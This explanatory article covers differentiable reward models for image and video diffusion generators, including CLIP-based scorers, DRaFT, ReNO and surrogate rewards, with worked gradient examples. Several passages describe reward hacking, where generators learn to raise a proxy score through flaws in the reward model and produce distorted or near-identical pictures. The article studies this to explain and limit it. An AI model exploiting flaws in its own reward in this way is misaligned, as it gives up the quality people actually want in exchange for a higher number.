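# Differentiable reward models for image and video generators

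## What is a differentiable reward for an image or video generator?

A differentiable reward is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a generated image or video a single score and has a usable gradient. The gradient shows how the score would change if any part of the image or video changed slightly. Developers use these rewards after a generator's main training to steer it towards outputs that follow the prompt more closely or that people like better. The results therefore depend on how well the score matches what people want.

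Take the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors". Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, scored a generated picture for this prompt with HPS (the Human Preference Score, a network trained on people's choices between pictures) and got 0.2795. Suppose someone wants a higher number. Which way should each pixel change? A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values, and nudging them one at a time would take that many runs of the scorer. Backpropagation, the procedure behind the training of neural networks, delivers all 786,432 answers in one backward pass. Together they form the reward gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x r$, and for a small change $\delta$ to the picture $x$

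$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla_x r(x)\cdot\delta .$$

Making a pixel slightly bluer raises the score if the gradient entry for its blue value is positive, and making it slightly less blue raises the score if the entry is negative.

### From noise to pixels

Developers usually want the generator to make higher-scoring pictures, not just to edit one finished picture, so the gradient has to pass back from the pixels into the process that produced them. For images and video, that process is now mostly diffusion or its close relative, flow matching (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026, *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*). Both start from random noise and remove it step by step, with a text prompt as an extra input.

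Image and video generators usually work in a compressed space, which reduces the computation needed at every step. An encoder network compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels. Together, the two networks form a variational autoencoder (VAE). Video encoders compress along time as well as height and width, as the array shapes in *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) show.

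Training takes the clean latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape: $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the clean latent to pure noise, with velocity $\epsilon - z_0$. The generator is a network $v_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, with weights $\theta$ and prompt $c$, which training fits to this velocity by least squares. Many different pictures could produce the same noisy latent, so the best fit is the average velocity over all of them.

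It is possible to leap from any $z_t$ to a finished latent at once, by computing $z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. This is the one-step clean estimate. Near $t=1$ it comes out as a blur, because it averages over so many candidates. The sampler therefore moves a short way, recomputes the velocity, and moves again. With times running down from $t_N=1$ to $t_0=0$, and $z_i$ for the latent at time $t_i$, the simplest rule is the Euler update:

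$$z_{i-1} = z_i - (t_i - t_{i-1})\,v_\theta(z_i, t_i, c).$$

With 25 equal steps, each step covers 0.04 of the way, so a latent entry of 0.80 with a predicted velocity of 0.50 becomes 0.78. After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into the picture $x_0$. A rollout is one full run of the sampler, from noise to finished latent. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 25 steps per rollout when fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, and 50 when making pictures for evaluation.

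Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 mix in noise at different proportions, and some of their samplers add a little fresh noise at every step. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, treat the two families as one process with different noise schedules, which is close enough here.

The important property for rewards is that the whole chain is smooth. A slight change in the starting noise or the weights slightly changes every later latent and the final pixels, and the chain rule can be used to calculate how much. Language models lack this property because they pick each token from a fixed vocabulary, where there is no slightly different token to move towards. Liang and colleagues use this difference to explain why reward training for language models had to use other methods, which image researchers then borrowed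 even though their own samplers did not require it.

### Where the score comes from

Many image rewards start from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs. The loss pushes up the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the $N$ true pairs and pushes it down for the $N^2-N$ false ones. Their batch size was 32,768, which gives just over a billion false pairs per step. After training, the vectors for the text "a photo of a cat" and a picture of a cat are close together. The cosine similarity between a picture's vector and its prompt's vector is therefore already a crude differentiable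 reward.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A developer can ask it a question about a picture and use the probability of a given answer as the score. Hong and colleagues asked a VLM called Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts, then divided the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This score varies smoothly with the pixels, unlike a written answer, which consists of discrete tokens.

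Neither kind of network measures what people like until someone trains it on human judgments. These mostly come as comparisons: a person sees two pictures for the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers picture $A$ to picture $B$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A,c)-r(B,c))}} .$$

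Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. As *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains, training adjusts the scorer to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula, which in practice means that the chosen picture must score higher. Adding 10 to every score does not change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also places all pictures for a prompt on a single scale from worse to better, even where two groups of people would order them differently.

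HPS and PickScore, two of the most common preference models, are CLIP networks fine-tuned on such choices. Their raw scores are close together, but small gaps can matter because CLIP multiplies its cosines by a learned factor before comparing them. Radford and colleagues capped that factor at 100, which would turn a gap of 0.02 between two cosines into a gap of 2.

### The objective and two ways to pursue it

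Write $\epsilon$ for the starting noise and $x_0$ for the decoded picture that the sampler makes from it. The usual goal is to find weights that maximise the expected reward, meaning the average score over prompts and starting noise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\ \epsilon}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big], \qquad x_0 = \mathrm{decode}\big(\mathrm{sample}_\theta(\epsilon, c)\big).$$

(It is also possible to leave the weights alone and search for better starting noise, at the price of a new search for every prompt.)

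Taken literally, this objective has an unattractive optimum. Nothing in it rewards variety, so for each prompt the best possible generator would produce the single highest-scoring picture again and again. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard correction, which subtracts $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of pictures has moved from the pretrained one. The optimum then becomes

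$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

If one picture scores $\alpha$ higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. Pictures that the pretrained model would never make still have zero probability. Many training runs omit the penalty or replace it with a looser constraint.

Policy-gradient methods pursue the objective with the score alone. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a random choice: the network sets a distribution, and the sampler draws the next latent from it. The gradient of the objective with respect to the weights is then

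$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{i-1}\mid z_i, c)\Big].$$

The update makes the random draws in a rollout more probable in proportion to the rollout's final score. The reward is only a multiplier, so anything that returns a number can supply it. Most recent work of this kind builds on Flow-GRPO, which first has to add randomness to the flow sampler because the sampler's steps are otherwise deterministic. It then generates a group of images for one prompt and compares each image's score with the group's average. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

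Direct reward optimisation follows the gradient of the reward itself. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c),$$

where the last factor is the pixel gradient from the bird example and the first carries it back through decoder and sampler. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a policy-gradient method gets one number from the scorer. A direct method gets that number and 786,432 more, each with a sign.

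As expected, the extra information saves a lot of sampling. In an early result, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise a predicted aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of an animal. Their direct method, DRaFT, raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. However, the task was narrow, the model is old, and DDPO belongs to the first generation of policy-gradient methods.

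The gap is smaller in newer comparisons. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev for 300 iterations on version 2.1 of HPS, where the original model averages 0.308. Three older direct methods scored between 0.385 and 0.388, their own method, LeapAlign, scored 0.409, and the policy-gradient method MixGRPO scored 0.369. MixGRPO was also optimising two other rewards, however, so this is not quite a fair comparison. In a second test, they trained every method on HPS alone and evaluated it on GenEval, a rule-based check of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. LeapAlign scored 0.742, MixGRPO 0.723 and the best of the older direct methods 0.710. A direct method can therefore score lower than a policy-gradient method, and part of the reason is which steps of the rollout its gradient reaches.

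Inefficient policy-gradient updates can damage the generator as well as slow training. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue that only a small part of each Flow-GRPO update raises the reward. The rest pushes the generator in random directions, and over a long run this drift causes visible damage. Their own method falls between the two approaches. It generates two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise, scores both, and moves the generator along the difference between them, towards the better one. This gives a rough gradient without differentiating the scorer.

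Direct methods can only use differentiable rewards. A person's choice between two pictures supplies no gradient, and neither does a count of correctly placed objects. In one of DDPO's experiments, a VLM described the picture and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt, but gradients can't pass through the written description. Being able to use such rewards can help a great deal. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO raised GenEval accuracy from 63 to 95 percent, far above anything in the LeapAlign comparison, although Flow-GRPO used a different base model and, more importantly, could train on GenEval's own rules. Direct methods also need memory for the network's intermediate results at every step they differentiate, and a gradient that travels back through many steps can grow out of control, as Wang and colleagues explain.

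### A stand-in for what people want

McAllister and colleagues distinguish the "true reward", which would cover everything people hope for in a picture, from the proxy rewards that developers can compute. Nobody can write down the true reward, so developers use a learned score instead, fitted to a finite number of choices that particular people made between pictures from particular generators. The score's accuracy on pictures unlike those is unknown, and optimisation tends to produce such pictures.

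Hong and colleagues had a second picture for the bird and the scissors. Human annotators had marked the first as free of artifacts and the second as flawed, yet the second scored higher on HPS, 0.2988 against 0.2795. If a generator moved from the first picture to the second, HPS would score the change as an improvement. Across 202 such pairs, HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108, barely better than chance. The researchers chose these pairs to probe one weakness, so the result is weak evidence of how HPS does on ordinary comparisons.

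Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality people care about falls. The generator produces pictures that score highly because of errors in the reward model. These pictures may be oversaturated, distorted or nearly identical to one another.

Clark and colleagues saw this in 2023, when their animal pictures first improved and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Some researchers suspect, plausibly, that direct methods are more prone to it because the gradient leads toward whatever raises the score, including flaws. But it also happens without the gradient. Hong and colleagues got their distorted pictures from reinforcement learning on scores alone, and McAllister and colleagues saw artifacts appear in Flow-GRPO's pictures after long enough training.

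## What makes a reward differentiable in pixels or latents?

A reward is differentiable in the latent if every operation between the latent and the score has a usable derivative. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives, so one operation with a zero derivative removes the gradient for everything before it. In practice, making a reward differentiable mostly means finding and replacing such operations.

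### From the score back to the latent

Take a CLIP-type scorer and a picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The decoder $D$ turns the latent $z$ into pixels. A resizing step $R$ shrinks the picture to the resolution that the scorer accepts, and a normalisation step $N$ rescales its colour values. The image encoder $E$ then outputs a vector $v$, and the reward head $h$ turns that vector into a score:

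$$r(z) = h\big(E(N(R(D(z))))\big).$$

Every operation has a Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input. Writing $J$ for these tables, the reward gradient with respect to the latent is

$$\nabla_z r = J_D^{\top} J_R^{\top} J_N^{\top} J_E^{\top}\,\nabla_v h .$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, multiplying each Jacobian by the vector that arrives from the right without writing out the full matrix. Writing it out would be impractical. For a 512 by 512 image, $J_D$ alone relates 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 latent values, so it has nearly 13 billion entries. The formula omits the text encoder because the prompt stays the same, so the encoder needs no gradient.

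The reward head strongly affects the gradient's magnitude, which varies widely between rewards. To compensate for this when training on three scores at once, Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and an aesthetic predictor a weight of 0.05. They chose the weights by trying a few settings and judging the images.

The image encoder is the deepest component, but it is differentiable because its layers consist of matrix multiplications and smooth functions. Its weights stay frozen during reward training, but the gradient still passes through to the input. The same is true of the decoder. Clark and colleagues backpropagated through Stable Diffusion's frozen decoder and trained only LoRA weights (small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights) in the denoising network. Adapting the decoder as well had not helped in their early tests.

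Normalisation barely matters for differentiability. CLIP's standard preprocessing subtracts a constant from each colour channel, which doesn't change the gradient, and divides by a number near 0.27, which makes the gradient about 3.7 times larger.

Resizing matters more. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of pixels in the large one, and the backward pass distributes the gradient among them with the same weights. Many CLIP models take only 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, or 150,528 values, so at least four fifths of the independent ways to change a 512 by 512 picture have no effect on the score. A gradient through such a scorer can't repair skin texture or tiny lettering that disappears when the picture shrinks. CLIP's preprocessing also crops the picture to a central square, which leaves 44 percent of a 16:9 picture with no gradient.

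The decoder's backward pass turns the pixel gradient into a smaller latent gradient, with one value for every 48 pixel values. Each latent value affects a patch of the image, so its gradient sums contributions from many pixels. A single bright speck may be impossible to produce by changing the latent, even if it would raise the score. Optimizing the latent therefore probably avoids some of the pixel noise that editing pixels directly would introduce, but not distortions that the decoder can produce.

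### A cosine score worked by hand

Two dimensions are enough to see what a CLIP-type head does to the gradient. Let the text vector be $t = (1, 0)$ and the image vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is simply their dot product, 0.60. With $\theta$ for the angle between them and hats for vectors scaled to length 1, the gradient with respect to the image vector is

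$$\nabla_v \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\|v\|}\big(\hat t - \cos\theta\;\hat v\big) = (1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48).$$

Adding 0.1 times this gradient moves the image vector to (0.664, 0.752). Its length is now about 1.003, and the cosine has risen to about 0.662.

The gradient is at right angles to the image vector, since $0.6 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0$. This is because stretching the vector doesn't change its angle, so moving along its own direction doesn't change the score. With a plain dot product, the gradient here would be (1, 0), and making the image vector longer would raise the score. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) traces the difference to the scaling to length 1, whose Jacobian removes the part of the gradient that lies along the vector.

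The image vector's length still affects how fast the score changes. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) gives the size of the gradient as $\sin\theta / \|v\|$. If the image vector doubles to (1.2, 1.6), the score is still 0.60 but the gradient halves. The same step size then raises the cosine only to about 0.616, a quarter of the earlier gain. The gradient also shrinks as the two vectors align, because $\sin\theta$ approaches zero.

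Draganov and colleagues also prove that a gradient step applied directly to the vector can never shorten it. In reward training, however, the gradient continues through the frozen encoder to the picture, and the changed picture's vector can be longer or shorter.

### Rounding and clipping

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding to whole numbers gives a function that is flat between sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and a scorer that reads saved files provides no gradient for training the generator. The easy fix is to score the decoder's unrounded output during training, which differs from the saved image by at most half a level per colour value.

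JPEG compression depends on rounding. It converts the colours, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. Everything before the rounding is differentiable. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to protect face photos with faint perturbations that survive upload to social media. They found that no pixels received a gradient through standard JPEG, but all of them did after one change to the rounding step.

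The straight-through estimator rounds as usual in the forward pass but uses a derivative of 1 in the backward pass, as if the output equalled the input. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) explains the justification. If uniform random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is added to 2.3 before rounding, the result is 3 in 30 percent of cases and 2 in the rest, which averages to 2.3. Rounding with this noise returns its input on average, so the derivative of that average is 1.

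*The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) uses a cubic curve instead, $[q] + (q-[q])^3$, where $[q]$ is the rounded value of $q$. At 2.3 it gives 2.027, with a slope of 0.27. This output is slightly off from the correct value of 2, but the slope is the curve's actual slope. The straight-through estimator outputs exactly 2 but uses a slope that rounding doesn't have. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reviews approximations of this kind and introduces one that came 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG on average, which is less than half the squared error.

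A non-zero gradient can still be badly behaved. Fardin and colleagues obtained gradients ranging in size from $10^4$ to $10^9$, and they had to start with light compression because heavy compression made the signal too noisy. Their experiments covered only four photos.

Clark and colleagues built a JPEG reward for DRaFT, their direct method. File size is a whole number of bytes and has no gradient, so they rewarded low compression damage instead. They rewrote JPEG's compression $c$ and decompression $d$ in JAX, a library that differentiates programs automatically, set the compression ratio to four to one, and used

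$$r(x_0) = -\,\|x_0 - d(c(x_0))\|^2 .$$

The generator learned to make pictures with plain backgrounds and little fine detail. With the reward's sign flipped, it filled them with fine texture. When that training went too far, the pictures began to lose their meaning, and an octopus had more than eight arms.

The right way to handle rounding depends on the reward. This formula uses the picture both before and after compression. Suppose that a JPEG coefficient is 2.3 before rounding and 2 afterwards, for a penalty of $0.3^2$. If rounding keeps its true derivative of zero, the gradient pushes 2.3 down towards 2, as intended. The straight-through estimator, the standard fix, would break this reward because its backward pass treats the original and rounded values as moving together, which makes their difference constant and the gradient zero.

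Clipping causes a similar problem at the ends of the colour range. Decoders can output values outside this range, which are usually clipped to 0 or 255. Pixels at 269 and 270 both become 255, so the derivative is zero and the pixel stays at full brightness even if a darker one would score higher. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) redefines the derivative of clipping as 1, which lets training darken the pixel. But in reward training, if the score rises with brightness, each update also pushes the unclipped value further past 255, with no visible effect.

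Resizing is linear and therefore differentiable, but it can still block the gradient from the reward to the generated image. Scorers often come with preprocessing code that resizes images using an ordinary image library, and automatic differentiation software doesn't track that library's operations. Developers have to reimplement the resizing with differentiable operations. They also have to match the library's interpolation and smoothing, or they will optimise a slightly different score from the published one.

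### Decisions, counts and captions

An object detector counts objects by comparing its confidence in each candidate with a threshold. The count might stay at three while the confidences change, then jump to four when another one crosses the threshold. A differentiable reward instead uses the confidences themselves, which vary smoothly with the pixels.

Clark and colleagues did this with OWL-ViT, a detector that takes text queries and returns boxes with scores. They tried rewards based on the sum of the scores and on the areas of the boxes, and both worked well. For the prompt "a farmer market", most of the original pictures had people in the background. Training the generator to minimise detections of "a person" and "people" left only vegetables in the pictures. When it was trained to maximise detections of "strawberry" instead, it put more and more strawberries into bowls of fruit.

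Softening a decision changes the target slightly. Two strawberries detected with confidence 0.5 each count as much as one detected with confidence 1. This matters a lot when the prompt asks for exactly three strawberries, but hardly at all when the aim is "more strawberries" or "no people".

Rewards that depend on written text are also hard to differentiate, because text is discrete. For simple questions, the reward can instead be the probability a model assigns to "yes". It is harder to find a differentiable substitute for a full caption or for optical character recognition (OCR), where a program reads the lettering in a picture and compares it with the requested text. A person's vote provides no internal probability to use as a substitute.

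### Learned surrogates

The remaining option is to train a second network to imitate the reward, then follow that network's gradient. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) does this for generators that make a picture in one or two steps. Its method, LaSRO, uses a surrogate that takes the latent directly as input. The surrogate is the encoder half of the denoising network in SDXL, an open image generator, with a small convolutional network on top that outputs the score.

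To train the surrogate, the generator first makes several latents for one prompt. The decoder turns them into pictures, which the real reward scores. The method picks a winner and a loser, and the surrogate learns to give the winner's latent the higher score, under the Bradley-Terry model. The decoder and the real reward only run forwards, so neither needs to be differentiable. After this initial training, the method alternates between updating the generator with the surrogate's gradient for a while and updating the surrogate on the generator's newest outputs.

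Jia and colleagues tried two rewards that have no gradient. The first was the average of a VLM's yes-or-no answers about whether each object in the prompt was present and had the right attribute. The second was a caption-matching score like the one in DDPO's experiment. LaSRO could train on both, but the policy-gradient methods they tried were unstable.

The LaSRO paper also tests the method on ImageReward, a preference model that has a gradient, but treats it as if it had none. LaSRO raised a two-step generator's score from 0.781 to 0.998, while the best of three rival methods reached 0.836. These scores show how well LaSRO raises a given reward, but they don't measure whether people liked the pictures better.

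The reward has no gradient, so the generator is trained with the gradient of the surrogate, a smooth function fitted to rankings of a limited number of images. This function can rank those images correctly and still slope the wrong way elsewhere. As the generator changes, its output also drifts away from the surrogate's training data. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *TDM-R1* by comparing a frozen surrogate with one that kept training alongside the generator. With the continually trained surrogate, the accuracy of text in images improved faster and ended higher.

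Unlike LaSRO's, their surrogate holds two copies of a diffusion model, one trainable and one for reference. A latent scores highly if the trainable copy assigns it a much higher probability than the reference copy does. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the trainable copy learns to score the above-average ones higher than the rest.

Luo and colleagues used a learned gradient to raise GenEval accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92 with a generator that needs only 4 network evaluations per picture. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval from the same base model, but with 80 evaluations per picture. An aesthetic score kept out of training fell from 5.39 to 5.25 in the Flow-GRPO run and stayed level for Luo and colleagues (5.41 to 5.42). In a separate run, their method raised OCR accuracy from 0.55 to 0.95. On these numbers, a learned gradient can nearly match a policy-gradient method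 on a non-differentiable reward, which is a stronger result than LaSRO's.

Preference models such as HPS and PickScore, which stand in for human votes, are by far the most common surrogates. People can't score new images as fast as an OCR program can, so a preference model is harder to keep up to date with the generator's output than a surrogate for OCR. Uehara and colleagues argue that over-optimisation most needs attention when the reward is learned from a fixed collection of past feedback, as it is here.

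### Existing, affordable and useful gradients

Even when a reward is differentiable, computing its gradient may take too much memory or compute. The image encoder and the decoder store intermediate results in memory, in addition to those from the sampling steps. LaSRO's surrogate takes latents as input, so it doesn't need memory for the decoder. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use with LoRA and by recomputing some intermediate results when needed. Their smaller runs took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU v4 chips, so the compute required can be modest, at least for a model of that age and size.

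Many developers save memory by running networks in 16-bit arithmetic, but this can turn gradients into zeros because the format has no positive numbers below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Fardin and colleagues found that this happened to gradients in their VAE's encoder. They went back to 32 bits for that network and kept 16 bits for the larger denoising network.

A reward gradient that exists and fits in memory can still make images worse. Following it may not even be the best way to raise the reward it comes from. In one comparison, Jia and colleagues replaced LaSRO's surrogate with the true gradient of ImageReward, and the generator ended up with a lower ImageReward score than it had with the surrogate. They attribute this partly to the surrogate's tolerance of noise in the reward. Clark and colleagues used an ordinary image classifier as the reward. They prompted Stable Diffusion for a mouse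 and trained it until the classifier labelled the images "cat". The animals kept the shape of a mouse but took on the texture of a cat.

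## How does the reward's gradient reach the generator?

Developers can use the reward gradient to change either the starting noise of one picture or the generator's weights. Either way, the gradient must pass from the finished latent back through the sampler, which takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient explode. The methods differ mainly in how much of this backward pass they keep.

### Two obstacles in the sampler

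Write $h_i = t_i - t_{i-1}$ for the length of step $i$, and leave out the time and the prompt, so that the Euler update reads $z_{i-1} = z_i - h_i v_\theta(z_i)$. The steps count down, so step $N$ is the first and step 1 the last. A small change to $z_i$ affects the next latent directly and also through the network, whose velocity depends on $z_i$. The Jacobian of one step is therefore

$$M_i = \frac{\partial z_{i-1}}{\partial z_i} = I - h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial z_i}.$$

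The gradient with respect to the starting noise contains the product of all $N$ of these matrices. The gradient with respect to the weights is a sum, because the sampler uses the same weights at every step:

$$\frac{d z_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_1 M_2 \cdots M_{i-1}\; h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last step's term has no matrices in front of it, and the first step's term has $N-1$.

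In a toy sampler, the latent is a single number $z$, the network is $v = \theta z$ with $\theta = -1$, and sampling takes two steps of 0.5 from a starting noise of 1. The latent goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The last step contributes $-0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.75$ to the gradient of the final latent with respect to $\theta$. The first step contributes $-0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$, which the last step's Jacobian multiplies by 1.5 to give $-0.75$. The full gradient is $-1.5$.

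Memory is one obstacle, because a full backward pass needs the activations (each layer's intermediate results) from every step. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimated that storing them for 50 steps would take nearly a terabyte with the best models of the time.

Gradient checkpointing mostly solves the memory problem of backpropagating through the sampling steps. The program stores only the latent at each step and reruns the network during the backward pass, which adds one network run per step. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, fifty latents contain about 820,000 numbers and take up some 3 megabytes.

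The product of Jacobians is harder to deal with. If each matrix stretches the gradient by 10 percent, 49 of them stretch it by a factor of about 107, and at 20 percent the factor is about 7,600. If each one shrinks it by 10 percent, less than 1 percent remains. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, so a long product also turns the gradient towards the directions that stretch most. Checkpointing can't help because it computes the same product.

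### Changing the starting noise

DOODL, the method of Wallace and colleagues, optimises the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps. To save memory, it uses an invertible sampler that rebuilds the latents during the backward pass instead of storing them. The sampler carries two latents and updates each with the network's output for the other. Since one latent stays fixed during each update, the sampler can recompute the same network output and subtract it to recover the earlier state.

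The usual alternative at the time was to score a one-step estimate of the clean picture at every sampling step and nudge the current latent to raise that score. Early in sampling, this estimate can look quite different from the final picture, so its gradient may improve the estimate without improving the final picture. On two sets of difficult prompts, DOODL's pictures scored 3.1 and 2.6 percent higher on CLIP similarity than pictures guided by one-step estimates. Wallace and colleagues measured similarity with a different CLIP model from the one they used for guidance.

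The more exact gradient didn't help with every reward. When DOODL optimised for an aesthetic score, raters preferred its pictures to the unoptimised ones by 58 percent to 31, but preferred them to pictures from one-step guidance by only 48 percent to 45. Wallace and colleagues suggest that vivid colours and contrast raise the aesthetic score, and that these may not need such a precise gradient. DOODL was also more likely to warp the picture's content.

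Noise optimisation needs a constraint because the generator was trained only on typical noise. A random array of 16,384 independent standard normal values almost always has a length close to 128, the square root of 16,384. An array of length 200 is far outside this range, and the generator may produce nonsensical output from it. DOODL rescales the noise to its original length after every update.

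Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, avoided the long backward pass by choosing a different generator. They used models that other researchers had trained to imitate a many-step sampler in a single network call. With one step there is only one set of activations to store and no long product of Jacobians. Their update is

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\epsilon\Big[K(\epsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(\epsilon,c),\,c\big)\Big],$$

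where $G$ is the generator with its decoder, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of reward $r_i$. The term $K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\epsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\epsilon\|^2$, for noise with $d$ values, is largest when the noise has length $\sqrt{d-1}$. It does the job of DOODL's rescaling, but as a pull towards the typical length instead of a fixed rule.

ReNO adds up four rewards (CLIP similarity, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward), runs 50 updates and keeps the highest-scoring picture from the run. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, this takes 20 seconds and 15 GB of memory per picture with SD-Turbo, a small one-step model. FLUX-schnell, with 12 billion weights, takes 30 seconds and 50 GB. HyperSDXL takes 50 seconds for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. In a direct comparison with CLIP similarity as the only reward, DOODL took 20 minutes and 40 GB, while ReNO took 10 seconds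 and 10 GB. ReNO also raised the score four times as much, although the two methods ran on different generators.

ReNO also raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62 and FLUX-schnell's from 0.64 to 0.72. GenEval relies on an object detector that is not among ReNO's rewards, so these gains show improvement beyond the rewards ReNO optimizes. In a user study, people preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it in 77 percent of comparisons. Variety also increased slightly, with the average similarity between pictures from 50 different seeds falling from 0.770 to 0.712.

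This is probably partly because ReNO doesn't change the generator's weights. As long as the noise stays typical, the generator can only produce images it could have produced by chance. Eyring and colleagues still limit the number of updates because they expect the highest-scoring noise to exploit flaws in the rewards.

### Training on the last steps

Twenty seconds per image is too slow for many uses, and changing the generator's weights moves that computation into training. DRaFT, the direct method of Clark and colleagues, originally ran the backward pass through all 50 sampling steps, using activation checkpointing and LoRA.

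LoRA reduces a different part of the memory. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and outputs, a rank of 8 means 20,480 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million. Common optimisers keep two running averages for every trainable number, so the saving extends to those. LoRA does little about activations and nothing about the product of Jacobians. (Its weights can also be scaled down after training, which turned out to be useful against reward hacking.)

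DRaFT-K truncates the product by inserting a stop-gradient before the last $K$ steps. The stop-gradient passes the latent forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. The sum then has only $K$ terms, each with at most $K-1$ Jacobians. With $K=1$, the toy sampler's gradient is $-0.75$ instead of $-1.5$.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023 together with ImageReward, also differentiates through a single network call. It stops the sampler at a random late step, predicts the clean image in one step and scores that prediction. If it always stops at the last step, it is identical to DRaFT-1.

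The most efficient version in the DRaFT family is DRaFT-LV, where LV stands for "low variance". One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and starting noise, and run the sampler up to the last step without recording anything for the backward pass.
2. Run the last step with recording on, decode the latent, score the picture and compute the gradient with respect to the LoRA weights.
3. Treat the finished latent as a constant and mix in a little fresh noise, as much as the sampler's latent contained just before the last step.
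4. Remove this noise with one network call, decode and score the result, and add its gradient to the total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new noise. Clark and colleagues used two noisy copies.
6. Change the LoRA weights a little in the direction of the total.

Most of the computation in each round goes into the 50 sampling steps, so getting several gradients from the same image adds little. DRaFT-LV does this, and it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with about 10 percent more computation per round.

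In 2023 Clark and colleagues compared these variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPSv2 and measuring the same score on held-out prompts:

| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.3500 |
| Last step only | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

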